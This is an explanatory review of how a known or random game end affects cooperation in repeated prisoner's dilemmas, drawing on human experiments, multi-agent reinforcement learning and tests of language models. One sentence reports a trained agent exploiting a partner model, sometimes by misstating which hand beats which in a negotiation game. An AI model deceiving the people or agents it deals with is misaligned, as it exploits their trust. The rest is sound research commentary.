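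Duffy and colleagues suggest that some students were "sniping", or cooperating until they thought the last round had arrived and then defecting. Someone who knew when each game would end could have earned 4,680 points this way, compared with 4,050 for the best strategy without that knowledge. The students, who did not know, averaged 3,835. The decline was stronger among those who scored higher on a short reasoning test, although they also made fewer plain mistakes, such as returning to cooperation after triggering permanent retaliation.

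Duffy and colleagues inferred sniping from the pattern of choices, so the evidence for it is indirect. Students may instead have wrongly believed that a game became more likely to stop the longer it lasted. In either case, people behaved as if an end were approaching even though they had been correctly told that δ was constant.

In a more direct experiment, Reuben and Suetens asked players to choose one action in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. Players cooperated more often when choosing for a round that was not the last. The same person made both choices in the same round, so the two situations differed only in whether more rounds would follow. Few players cooperated when they knew the round was the last, even if they also knew that their partner was cooperating. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude from this and similar evidence that people in repeated games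 cooperate mainly to secure later cooperation.

Selten, Mitzkewitz and Uhlich objected in 1997 that subjects know no experiment can last forever, so backward induction should apply to random stopping just as it does when a designer announces a cap. Players don't seem to reason this way. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no evidence that cooperation collapses at the end of sessions with random stopping, although it does collapse in games of known length.

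### The lengths people have already seen

People also respond to how long their earlier games lasted, although under random stopping those lengths don't help predict the length of the next game if players know δ. In the pooled data, where players usually changed partners between games, a player whose previous game had lasted 15 rounds was about 6 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of the next game than a player whose previous game had lasted five.

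Most subjects could work out the expected length. When Dal Bó asked them for it, 71% gave the exact answer for δ = 1/2 and 56% for δ = 3/4. The effect may come from the minority who could not, or a long game may change players' view of how much cooperation is worth, even if they know the average length.

The previous partner's behaviour had a larger effect. Players were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their last partner had done so. Earlier games played under other rules also had an effect. At δ = 1/2, Dal Bó's subjects cooperated 38% of the time if they had just played at δ = 3/4, but 15% if they had just played one-shot games.

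With random stopping, how cooperation develops depends partly on luck. If early games happen to be short, players may become less willing to cooperate, which gives their next partners a reason to cooperate less too. Because players within a group influence each other, experiments that compare termination rules need several independent groups under each rule.

Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared several ways of imitating an endless game. In one, people play a fixed block of rounds without knowing whether the game has already stopped at random partway through. Only rounds before the stopping point count towards their pay, and a new block begins if the game did not stop. This lets the experimenter observe more rounds while keeping the end uncertain. People responded to future incentives only under methods that used random stopping, and they cooperated most under ordinary random stopping.

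### When partners can react almost at once

A known end does not always reduce cooperation. In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2011), 192 people played prisoner's dilemmas on touch screens and could change their action every 0.16 seconds. Each person played 23 games, almost always against a new partner. Games either lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds, with the remaining time shown on screen, or stopped at random, with the same average lengths.

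| | Known, 60 s | Random, average 60 s | Known, 20 s | Random, average 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent cooperating | 65.5% | 66.9% | 63.3% | 52.3% |
| Cooperating at the start | 82.5% | 75.1% | 82.6% | 65.9% |
| Cooperating at the end | 18.1% | 64.9% | 15.8% | 46.8% |

In the 60-second games, average cooperation was almost the same under both rules. In the 20-second games, it was 11 points higher with a known end. The endgame effect was very large but lasted only the last few seconds. Averaging over the whole game would therefore hide it, while measuring only the final instant would make a known end seem very harmful to cooperation.

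Pairs also learned to defect later as they gained experience, the opposite of what other experiments had found. In the 60-second games with a known end, pairs who had been cooperating gave up mutual cooperation for good about 5.8 seconds before the end in the first eight games and 3.4 seconds before it in the last seven.

Fast reactions reduce the benefit of defecting first. If a partner can retaliate after half a second, a player who defects ten seconds early gains for half a second and loses for nine and a half. A player who waits until near the end loses little even if the partner defects slightly sooner. In Dal Bó's four-round games, by contrast, players had to wait at least one round, a quarter of the game, to retaliate.

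This explains why a known end did little to reduce cooperation, but not why random stopping produced less cooperation in the short games. The probability of continuing from one 0.16-second step to the next was 0.992, far above any relevant threshold. Bigoni and colleagues know of no theory that predicts more cooperation at the start when the end is known. They suggest that a fixed duration may help players settle on the cooperative equilibrium. They ran only two sessions for each combination of rule and length, so the advantage of a known end in short games needs confirmation.

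### Applying these results to trained agents

A reinforcement learner may play thousands or millions of episodes, so experienced players are a better guide to its behaviour than people in their first game. Their behaviour suggests a larger difference between termination rules, and stronger endgame effects when agents can detect a fixed end. However, people in laboratory experiments rarely play more than a few dozen games, so the evidence can't show the effects of much longer training.

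People also start with habits and expectations from ordinary life, where relationships seldom have an announced last day. This may be why inexperienced players often cooperate in games with a known end. An agent that starts with random behaviour has no such habits. Language models, which researchers have since tested on similar games, differ from such an agent because they have learned from human writing.

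The termination rule largely determines how much weight human subjects put on future rounds, because they receive the sum of their points within an hour or so and have little reason to discount a round that comes a minute later. A trained agent's learning algorithm usually discounts future rewards as well, so a continuation probability δ copied from a human experiment may be too low. With δ = 0.6 and a discount factor γ = 0.8, for example, the combined weight on the next round is 0.48, below the threshold of 0.5 for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

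Experimenters tell their subjects δ, the chance of another round, but an ordinary reinforcement learner has to infer it from the episodes it experiences. If people who know δ still react to a run of short games, an agent that has only those games to learn from may react more. Training on many episodes at once reduces the influence of such runs, because each update then reflects a wider range of lengths.

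Dal Bó's subjects also carried defection over from one-shot games into longer ones. Competing agents that train on short episodes first might do the same, and a designer could test this by training a second group on full-length episodes from the start.

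## Experiments with agents trained together

People with experience of repeated games usually cooperate more when a game stops at random than when they know its last round. Reinforcement learners respond similarly if their partner already retaliates against defection. But when two ordinary learners train against each other, they usually end up defecting in every round, even in games with no predictable end, so there is little cooperation for the termination rule to preserve.

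### Learning against a partner that retaliates

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained Q-learning agents against either TIT FOR TAT or another Q-learner. All the agents trained against TIT FOR TAT learned to play optimally against it. The optimal policy depends on how the game ends. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, cites their work for the finding that a Q-learner facing TIT FOR TAT cooperates until the last step of a fixed-length game and indefinitely in an endless one.

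With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting in the last round gains a learner 2 points, but only if it can recognise that round. A learner that sees only the previous round's moves cannot distinguish the last round from any other round that follows mutual cooperation, and defecting in all such rounds would provoke retaliation from the start.

Jiralerspong and Gidel found that their learners defected against each other in an endless game. They also trained a learner against TIT FOR TAT in the same game. This learner saw only the outcome of the previous round, and it learned to cooperate whatever that outcome was. TIT FOR TAT never defects first, so the learner had no reason to learn to punish defection. Its policy scores well against TIT FOR TAT, but a partner that always defects could exploit it indefinitely.

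### Why two learners usually end up defecting

Sandholm and Crites found that learning was harder against another learner. As each agent adapts, it changes the problem the other has to solve, and neither starts with a policy designed to encourage cooperation. The agents that did best remembered more of the game's history, explored for longer, and stored their estimates in tables instead of recurrent networks.

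A short calculation shows how much reciprocity a learner needs from its partner. Baker used the payoffs T = 4, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −2. With these numbers, cooperating always costs a player 2 points and gives the partner 4, whatever the partner does. Suppose that the partner cooperates with probability p if the player cooperated in the previous round, and with probability q if the player defected. Cooperating now costs 2 points and raises the player's expected reward in the next round by 4(p − q), provided that there is a next round. It therefore pays only if

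4δ(p − q) > 2, which means p − q > 1/(2δ).

The table shows the difference between p and q that makes the two choices equally good, leaving out any discounting by the learning algorithm.

| Termination rule | Required difference between p and q |
|---|---|
| Random stopping, δ = 0.9 | 56 percentage points |
| Random stopping, δ = 0.6 | 83 percentage points |
| Fixed length of 10, rounds 1 to 9 | 50 percentage points |
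| Fixed length of 10, round 10 | No difference is large enough |

An untrained network hardly responds to its partner's last move, so p and q start out almost equal and defecting earns nearly 2 points a round more than cooperating. As both agents learn this, p and q fall, so strong reciprocity would have to emerge before then. Random stopping removes the known last round, in which cooperation can't be rewarded later, but in every other round the learner still needs a partner that responds strongly to its moves. In rounds 1 to 9, the fixed length requires slightly less reciprocity than random stopping does, because another round is certain to follow.

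(Learners don't always fail to coordinate. Pricing algorithms can settle on high prices together, which is a problem for their customers.)

### Random stopping with selfish agents

Baker trained pairs of agents using PPO and recurrent networks. Each episode had a 0.1 chance of ending at every step, so episodes lasted 10 steps on average. The agents saw both players' previous moves and the current step number, but not the length of the episode. The algorithm's discount factor was 0.998, so the stopping rule accounted for nearly all the discounting. The stopping rule and discount factor together gave the next step a weight of about 0.898.

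The visible step number was harmless because, with a constant chance of stopping, agents can't use it to predict how many steps remain. They could still use it for other purposes, such as always cooperating on the first step. They might also behave oddly at step numbers they have rarely seen, since fewer than 5% of episodes reach step 30.

For evaluation, Baker ran episodes of exactly 10 steps and counted the defections. This didn't reintroduce an endgame effect, because Baker didn't tell the agents the length, and 90% of the training episodes that reached step 10 had continued past it.

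With unmodified rewards, the agents converged on constant defection. The payoffs did not make this inevitable, because cooperation can be an equilibrium in this game at any δ of at least 0.5. At δ = 0.9, a player choosing between a grim trigger and permanent defection does better with the grim trigger if the partner is at least 11% likely to use it too.

### Making agents unsure of each other's motives

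Baker obtained cooperation by changing the rewards during training. In each episode, the environment decided at random whether the agents shared rewards and with what weights. For example, an agent might receive 60% of its own reward plus 40% of its partner's. If cooperating lowers its own reward by 2 points and raises its partner's by 4, the agent loses 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points and gains 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so it benefits immediately, without any threat of retaliation. With these payoffs, cooperating benefits the agent whenever its partner's reward has more than a third of the weight.

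Each agent saw only a noisy version of the weights, along with how noisy its own information was. An agent that doesn't know whether its partner shares its rewards can learn something from the partner's last move. Baker hypothesized that this uncertainty would teach agents to respond to each other, which untrained agents fail to do. He called the method randomized uncertain social preferences.

He then tested the agents in the ordinary game, without shared rewards or noise. They cooperated with each other, and they defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. The results depended heavily on the details of the training.

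| Rewards and information in training | Behaviour in the ordinary game |
|---|---|
| No shared rewards | Constant defection |
| Random sharing, with separate noise and noise levels for each agent | Cooperation, with punishment of defectors |
| Random sharing, with separate noise but the same noise level | Cooperation, often even with a constant defector |
| Random sharing, with both agents seeing the same noisy weights | Constant defection |
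| Nearly equal sharing between partners, with no noise | No reciprocity |

Agents began cooperating sooner when the maximum noise level was higher, and Baker considered some uncertainty important for stable reciprocity. It also helped to replace an agent with one of its earlier versions 10% of the time, which exposed the agents to more varied partners. In two grid-world games about shared resources, however, random sharing worked just as well without uncertainty.

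Baker also tested how agents trained with random stopping act on the last step. Three agents took turns, with two playing while the third watched, in episodes that averaged 20 steps. Baker replaced one agent with a program that always cooperated or always defected, and kept a trained agent out of play until the last step, when it first played against the program. The trained agent usually responded in kind, cooperating with the cooperator and defecting against the defector. A selfish agent that knew this was the last step would have defected against both. Agents trained without shared rewards, or without uncertainty, never learned to reciprocate in this test.

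Selfish agents also failed in two larger games with random lengths. In Prisoner's Buddy, five agents earn points by choosing each other as partners, and can abandon one partner for another. Selfish agents formed no partnerships and earned nothing. In Oasis, three simulated bodies compete for enough food to support two. Selfish agents died more often than agents trained with uncertain preferences, and the deaths were spread fairly evenly among the three, so no two of them had formed a lasting alliance. (Baker's appendix gives the chance of stopping in Oasis as 0.001% per step, but the stated mean of 1,000 steps requires 0.1%.)

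All of these agents trained with random stopping, so the experiments show that random stopping isn't enough to produce cooperation, but not whether it is necessary. With the same uncertain preferences and a fixed length of ten steps, agents might still learn to cooperate until shortly before the end. There is some reason to expect this, because in Kreps and colleagues' model, doubts about the other player can sustain cooperation until near a known last round.

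### Language models trained on ten-round games

Unlike these agents, language models often cooperate before any training on the game. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether this keeps them from ending up in mutual defection. They trained models on three games, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. To make the game harder to recognise, they called the two actions A and B.

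Every game had a hidden fixed length of ten rounds. The prompt asked the model to maximise its total points "over all rounds" but did not say how many there were. The model's input included the earlier rounds, so it could count them and learn over many games that round 10 was always the last. The training algorithm summed rewards only up to round 10, with γ = 0.9, and did not estimate any rewards after that.

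For ordinary reinforcement learning, Piche and colleagues used a version of GRPO, a common method for training language models. The models play a group of games from the same random starting conditions, and training reinforces the choices made in games that score above the average of the others. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all converged towards the payoffs of mutual defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, their payoffs started above that level and drifted down to it.

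The same thing happened in Trust-and-Split, a game in which two players exchange messages before dividing ten coins. Each holds a private rock-paper-scissors hand. The player with the winning hand values the coins more, so the total payoff is highest if that player takes them all. After ordinary training, the agents described their hands honestly and then both demanded all ten coins.

Piche and colleagues report in a footnote that it made no difference whether episodes had fixed or random lengths, but they give no data. If the claim refers to ordinary reinforcement learning, it is unsurprising, because agents that defect in every round have no cooperation to abandon in the last one. Fixed and random lengths would then produce the same result even if random stopping could protect existing cooperation.

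If the claim refers to agents that do cooperate, defection in the last round could be hard to see in the main results, which are average rewards. A pair that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in round 10 averages 2.8 points a round, compared with 3 for a pair that cooperates throughout. That difference would be easy to miss among runs that vary a good deal.

### How Advantage Alignment treats the last round

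Piche and colleagues obtained cooperation with Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that takes into account how an agent's actions affect its partner's rewards. An agent's advantage in a round, A, measures how much better its discounted total from that round onwards was than the average in the comparison games. Ordinary training reinforces a choice in proportion to A. Advantage Alignment also uses the partner's advantage, B, and gives the choice in round t a credit of

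Aₜ + βγBₜ × (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …),

where β sets the strength of the extra term. If the agent has recently done better than average, the bracket is positive and the extra term reinforces actions that help the partner. If the agent has done worse than average, the term reinforces actions that hurt the partner. This encourages something like TIT FOR TAT.

The bracket contains only earlier rounds, so the extra term doesn't disappear at the end of the game. Suppose both agents cooperate in every round of every game in a comparison group, except that one agent defects in round 10 of one game. If we divide points by 5, as Piche and colleagues did, the defector gains 0.4 and its partner loses 0.6. Ordinary training gives the defection a credit of 0.4, so it becomes more likely.

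With Advantage Alignment at the paper's settings of β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the late gain also raises the defector's discounted totals from rounds 1 to 9, so the bracket comes to about 1.45. The extra term is 0.5 × 0.9 × (−0.6) × 1.45, or about −0.39, which reduces the credit for defecting from 0.4 to 0.01. The two terms almost cancel by coincidence, given these settings and this example, but the calculation shows that an algorithm can weaken the incentive to defect in the last round without hiding the end or changing when the game stops.

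In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and with a program that always cooperated. A program that always defected could exploit them only in the first round. When the extra term was removed by setting β to zero, the agents did not learn to cooperate, even though they still trained against their own earlier versions.

The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split ended in constant defection. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and produced malformed output.

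An ordinary learner trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent began to cooperate, much as earlier learners had against TIT FOR TAT. By contrast, a learner trained against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, learned to exploit it, sometimes by misstating which hand beats which. The same ordinary algorithm can therefore learn to cooperate or to exploit, depending on how its partner responds.

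### When consequences continue after the episode

An agent can safely defect at the end of an episode only if doing so doesn't affect its later rewards. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents over a long series of episodes, so that defecting at the end of one could affect rewards in the next. An ordinary learner plays a batch of episodes, updates its policy, and considers only the current episode when it acts. A learning-aware agent remembers earlier episodes in the series, and its training objective includes rewards from later ones.

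Suppose a series contains 20 episodes of ten steps each. If a learning-aware agent defects on step 10 of the first episode, its partner can't retaliate in that episode, but the defection becomes part of the data the partner learns from. The partner may then cooperate less in the other 19 episodes. Meulemans and colleagues derived an update for the learning-aware agent that takes this later effect into account. It credits each action with the rewards that follow in its own episode, and with later episodes' rewards averaged over the whole batch, because the partner's update affects every game in the batch. Two learning-aware agents can also retaliate more directly, since each remembers what the other did in the previous episode.

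This approach produced cooperation and high rewards in standard social dilemmas, including one adapted from Melting Pot, a collection of test environments for multi-agent learning. An agent might still defect on the last step of the last episode if it can recognise that step, because its action there has no later consequences. A designer who lets agents remember partners from one episode to the next should treat the whole series of episodes as the game and consider how it ends.

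### A comparison that changes only the termination rule

None of these experiments reports results for the same agents trained under two termination rules. A proper comparison would have to change only the termination rule. The ten-round prisoner's dilemma that Piche and colleagues used is a convenient starting point, because a game with δ = 0.9 also lasts ten rounds on average.

| Condition | When the game ends | What the agent receives | Discounting in training |
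|---|---|---|---|
| Known end | After round 10 | Earlier rounds and the number remaining | γ = 0.9 |
| Hidden end | After round 10 | Earlier rounds | γ = 0.9 |
| Hidden end, bootstrapped | After round 10 | Earlier rounds | γ = 0.9, with an estimated value after round 10 |
| Random end, unannounced | At random, δ = 0.9 | Earlier rounds | γ = 1 |
| Random end, announced | At random, δ = 0.9 | Earlier rounds and the value of δ | γ = 1 |

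The first two conditions differ only in what the designer tells the agent, and the second and third differ only in what the algorithm optimises. Comparing the hidden end with the unannounced random end shows the effect of actually making the length unpredictable.

The discount factors differ so that the next round has a weight of 0.9 in every condition, at least until round 10. Keeping γ at 0.9 under random stopping would lower that weight, which could discourage cooperation for reasons unrelated to the last round.

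Each rule would need testing with three kinds of training: against a fixed TIT FOR TAT partner, between two ordinary learners, and with a method that already produces cooperation, such as Advantage Alignment or uncertain preferences. Training against the fixed partner would confirm that agents can detect the end and exploit it. Two ordinary learners would probably defect under every rule. The third kind is the most informative because it could show whether a detectable end makes established cooperation unravel, and how far back from the last round the unraveling goes.

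The main measurements should be cooperation in the first round and in each of the last few rounds, not just average reward. Running the policies for 20 rounds would help show whether agents trained in the ten-round games had learned to count to round 10.

The GRPO method that Piche and colleagues used has no value estimate, so the bootstrapped condition would require adding one. In the random conditions, all games in a comparison group should have the same randomly drawn length. Otherwise a long game would score above the group average simply because it had more rounds.

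The comparison also needs many more training runs than usual. If six of eight runs reached cooperation under one rule and three of eight under another, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 31% of the time. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take roughly 25 runs per rule. Piche and colleagues report that each prisoner's dilemma run takes about six hours on one H100 GPU, so 25 runs under each of the five rules would take about 750 GPU-hours for each kind of training.

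## Language models told a known, unknown or random number of rounds

Several groups have varied the information about the number of rounds in existing language models' prompts, which avoids the hundreds of GPU-hours needed to train agents under several termination rules. The rewards aren't used to train the model, so a model that gains 2 points by defecting in round 10 is no more likely to do so in a fresh game. The results show how existing models respond to information about the horizon, but not what a model would learn from thousands of episodes that all end at the same point.

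A language model also differs from an untrained network because its training text covers the prisoner's dilemma at length, including the standard arguments about known and unknown endings. When its behaviour changes with the stated horizon, it may be working out the consequences of the rule or repeating an answer from that text, and most of these experiments can't distinguish the two.

### Ten announced rounds

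The largest study, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, none with a hidden or random ending. Ten of the games test cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Nearly all of the cooperation games last ten rounds. The prompt gives the total number of rounds, the current round number and the full history, and uses arbitrary letters in place of the words "cooperate" and "defect".

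The table shows how often some of the models cooperated at the beginning and end of these games, averaged over games and opponents.

| Model | Cooperation games | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
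| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54.1% in round 9 to zero in round 10, a clear endgame effect. Affonso describes this as the pattern of Google's newest models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate had already fallen to 30.4% by round 9. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 resembles Gemini 3 Pro more closely than Gemini 3.1 Pro does.

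Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 show no endgame effect. Their decline in cooperation between rounds 1 and 9 was probably caused more by their opponents than by the approaching end. Apart from GPT-5 Nano, the models in the table played only against fixed programs, which in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from one that always cooperates to one that always defects. A model that reciprocates soon stops cooperating with the hostile ones. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected, and about two thirds of its decline came in round 2. In round 10 it apparently kept cooperating with the opponents that were still cooperating.

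Over ten rounds against TIT FOR TAT, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating throughout earns 30 points, only 2 fewer than defecting in round 10 alone. Defecting throughout earns 14. GPT-5 Nano defected constantly, which is what backward induction prescribes for two selfish players who expect the same of each other, but is a very poor reply to TIT FOR TAT.

Affonso compares the Gemini pattern to the model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player builds a reputation for cooperating and exploits it near the end. A simpler explanation is that cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting is the best reply to a program that retaliates. The frontier models never played each other, so the experiment couldn't show whether two models that each defect in round 10 against such a program would start defecting in round 9 against each other.

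Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a goal in itself for the Claude models, since their written reasoning still mentions fairness in round 10. He also says they may not be inclined to apply backward induction. But defecting in a known last round takes only one step of reasoning, which is that nobody can retaliate afterwards. Cooperation in that round doesn't show whether a model failed to make this inference or made it and cooperated anyway.

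Averaging over games also makes the results harder to compare with theory. Affonso's "harsh" prisoner's dilemma pays 7 points for defecting alone and 3 for mutual cooperation, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points, more than they would get by cooperating. The game therefore fails the second condition in the usual definition of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the commons game, players harvest from a shared resource that collapses if they take too much. The equilibrium is to stop just short of collapse, so theory doesn't predict total defection there.

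The frontier models played each combination of game and opponent only once, but a drop from 33 games out of 61 to none is far too large to be noise. The more serious limitation is that every prompt included the number of rounds, so the data don't show whether Gemini 3 Pro would have cooperated in round 10 if Affonso had left it out.

### A local model that responds to the kind of horizon

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) varied what agents were told about the game's length. He used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four agents played a public goods game in which each received 20 tokens a round. Each token an agent put into the common pot returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens and the other three gained 0.4 each.

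In one version of the prompt, Teo told the models there would be ten rounds. In another, he told them there was no fixed end and an 80% chance of continuing after each round, and in a third he referred only to "a series of rounds". The instruction-trained 32-billion-parameter model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more under the 80% rule than under the ten-round rule, depending on how much randomness Teo allowed in its output. The smaller instruction-trained models contributed about the same under both rules, as did models of every size without instruction training.

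The large model's response is in the direction theory predicts. If all four agents contribute everything, each earns 32 tokens a round. An agent that keeps its 20 tokens while the others contribute earns 44 once, then 20 a round if the others stop contributing. The threshold for the chance of continuing is therefore (44 − 32)/(44 − 20) = 0.5, well below the 0.8 used here. An 80% chance of continuing gives an average of five rounds, half the length of the fixed game, so the model was not responding to a longer game.

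It is unclear whether the model used the figure of 80%. The random version also contained the phrase "no fixed end announced in advance", which could have produced the effect on its own. Teo didn't test other probabilities, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number from that of the wording.

None of the models lowered its contribution as the ten rounds ran out. Average contributions rose slightly at every model size, whereas they fell by 0.91 tokens a round in the human data Teo used for comparison. When Teo added a sentence telling the agent that this was the final round, the 32-billion-parameter model still contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings.

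Teo interprets this with level-k theory, which classifies players by how many steps of reasoning they take. A level-0 player chooses without strategy, and a player at each higher level gives the best reply to the level below. In his account, the model retrieves a level that its training associates with a type of game, such as "finite" or "indefinite", and uses it in every round instead of reasoning back from the end.

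The final-round test is weaker than it looks. The sample prompt in Teo's appendix gives the total as ten rounds, lists the results of only two and then describes the current round as the last. If the models received this version, the prompt contradicted itself, and they could reasonably ignore its last sentence. The ordinary prompts in the appendix also omit the current round's number, so the model had to count the rounds in its history. Affonso's prompts always gave both the current round's number and the total.

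Teo attributes the difference from Affonso's results to scale, since frontier models may be capable of backward induction while a 32-billion-parameter model isn't. That would fit Gemini 3 Pro but not Claude Opus 4.6, also a frontier model, which cooperated as often in round 10 as in round 9. The two studies also differ in model family, game and prompt wording, any of which could explain the difference in results.

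### Announced odds against an announced length

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) made a sharper comparison in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*. They copied the design of Dal Bó's experiment with students, and even told each model that it was a UCLA undergraduate. They used the first of his two sets of payoffs and the same fixed and random games, matched in average length. Their prompts for the random games described the same four-sided die.

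Four copies of each of six models played against one another. Each one-round figure in the table is based on 32 choices (four copies, four matches, two sessions), and the figures for longer games are based on more.

| Model | One round | δ = 0 | Two rounds | δ = 0.5 | Four rounds | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.9% | 31.2% | 37.5% | 48.4% | 46.9% | 36.6% |
| o1 | 0% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 9.0% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
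| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 25.0% | 22.7% | 21.1% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5% | 100% | 25.0% | 100% | 30.5% | 98.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.0% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 65.2% | 40.6% | 65.9% |

Average cooperation across all six models was close to the human rate, but the average combines two groups that behaved very differently. The six models together cooperated 37.8% of the time at δ = 0.75 and 24.0% in the four-round games, compared with 37.6% and 21.4% for people. The two Claude models averaged 82% at δ = 0.75 and 36% with four announced rounds. The other four averaged 14% and 18%, so they cooperated slightly less under random stopping.

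The first two columns describe the same game, because a game that continues with probability 0 (δ = 0) always lasts one round. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in every δ = 0 game and in only 37.5% of the fixed one-round games. The chance of future rounds can't explain the difference, because neither version had any. Zheng and colleagues suggest that language about the future in the prompt triggers cooperation whatever the actual incentives.

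Raising δ from 0.5 to 0.75 should also have increased cooperation, since mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in this game only when δ is at least about 0.54. People cooperated more at the higher value (37.6% against 27.4%), but the models' combined rate barely changed. Mentioning a die had a large effect on the Claude models, but changing its odds had hardly any. This resembles Teo's finding with Qwen, although here the experimenters did vary the probability.

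The sessions mixed all six models, and a model's cooperation after the first round depends partly on which opponents it met. That could explain some of the smaller differences in the longer games, but not the gap at δ = 0, where every model chose before seeing its opponent act.

### Withholding the number of rounds

Unlike the two comparisons above, *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) tests the simplest form of concealment, a fixed length hidden from the agents. Its prisoner's dilemmas always lasted ten rounds, but the agents knew this only in some games. The experiment covered a GPT-4 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large in five languages, with ten repetitions of each set-up and 72,000 individual choices in total.

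The payoffs were penalties. In the standard version, each agent lost 2 points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected, while a lone defector lost nothing and its partner lost 10. The pair therefore lost 4 points in total when both cooperated, 10 when one defected and 12 when both did, so a lower total indicates more cooperation. Harsher and milder versions changed the penalties for mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

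The written results contradict each other. Buscemi and colleagues first report that penalties in English were lower when the models did not know the number of rounds, particularly for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and take this as a sign of cooperation. They then report that not knowing the number raised penalties in all settings, and that the same two models did significantly better when they knew it, especially in English. The paper also describes the conditions in its main chart as knowing or not knowing the partner's personality, although the set-up withheld that information throughout.

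If the second account is right, the models cooperated more when they knew the number of rounds, the reverse of Dal Bó's result with people. If the first is right, hiding the end helped in at least one language. The published results therefore don't support either side. The experiment's design could answer the question well, though, and its framework is open source, so it could be rerun with current models.

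The assigned personalities would complicate the interpretation in any case, because a strong instruction about character can leave little room for the horizon to affect behavior. The prompt described each agent as either cooperative or selfish, and the authors report that knowing the number of rounds made no difference when both were selfish.

### Varying the chance that a match ends

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, told models the exact chance that the match would end after each round. In six of their seven tournaments, models from OpenAI and Google played against ten classic programs, such as TIT FOR TAT and the grim trigger. The seventh added Anthropic's Claude and set the three companies' models against a single program, which estimates its opponent's strategy from the opponent's moves. Each tournament had five phases. Strategies that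 scored well in one phase made up a larger share of the 24 players in the next, and unsuccessful ones could die out.

The main experiment used termination probabilities of 10% and 25%, once with older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and once with newer ones (GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). A further tournament used 75%. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, which give these average totals against a grim trigger:

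| Chance of ending after each round | Average length | Cooperate throughout | Defect throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 rounds | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 4 rounds | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 1.3 rounds | 4 | 5.3 |

A selfish player should therefore cooperate with a grim trigger in the first two cases and defect in the third. (Payne and Alloui-Cros also stopped any match that reached 30 rounds. At the 10% setting this affected about 4.7% of matches, and the cap isn't among the items they list as part of the prompt.)

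They report that the models changed their behaviour with the termination probability and often mentioned the time horizon when explaining their moves. Gemini adapted to the conditions and exploited cooperative opponents. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, which was disastrous in hostile tournaments. A low continuation probability didn't make every model defect, even though the prompt included an explicit instruction to maximise total score.

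It is hard to tell how much of this came from the stated probability, because each tournament ran only once and the mix of opponents changed from phase to phase as some strategies spread. A model may cooperate less at 25% than at 10% because it reasons about shorter matches, or because it faces less cooperative opponents. Running the same models against a fixed set of programs at each probability would separate these two explanations.

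The explanations need checking against the moves played. Payne and Alloui-Cros quote one from Gemini in the fourth round of a match with a 25% chance of ending. The explanation cites the opponent's two defections and gives the 25% chance as a reason to "prioritize maximizing my points in the short term". The opponent was a generous version of TIT FOR TAT, which starts by cooperating, defects only in reply to a defection, and forgives one defection in ten. Gemini must therefore have defected in the first two rounds, and the opponent's defections were retaliation.

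If Gemini had also defected in round 3, cooperating from then on would have earned 9.3 points on average, compared with 5.6 for defecting to the end. Gemini couldn't know which program it was facing, but cooperating would also have scored higher against plain TIT FOR TAT. Gemini's explanation mentions the probability, but its conclusion doesn't follow from it. Mentioning the horizon shows that a model has read that part of the prompt, but is much weaker evidence that the model has used it correctly.

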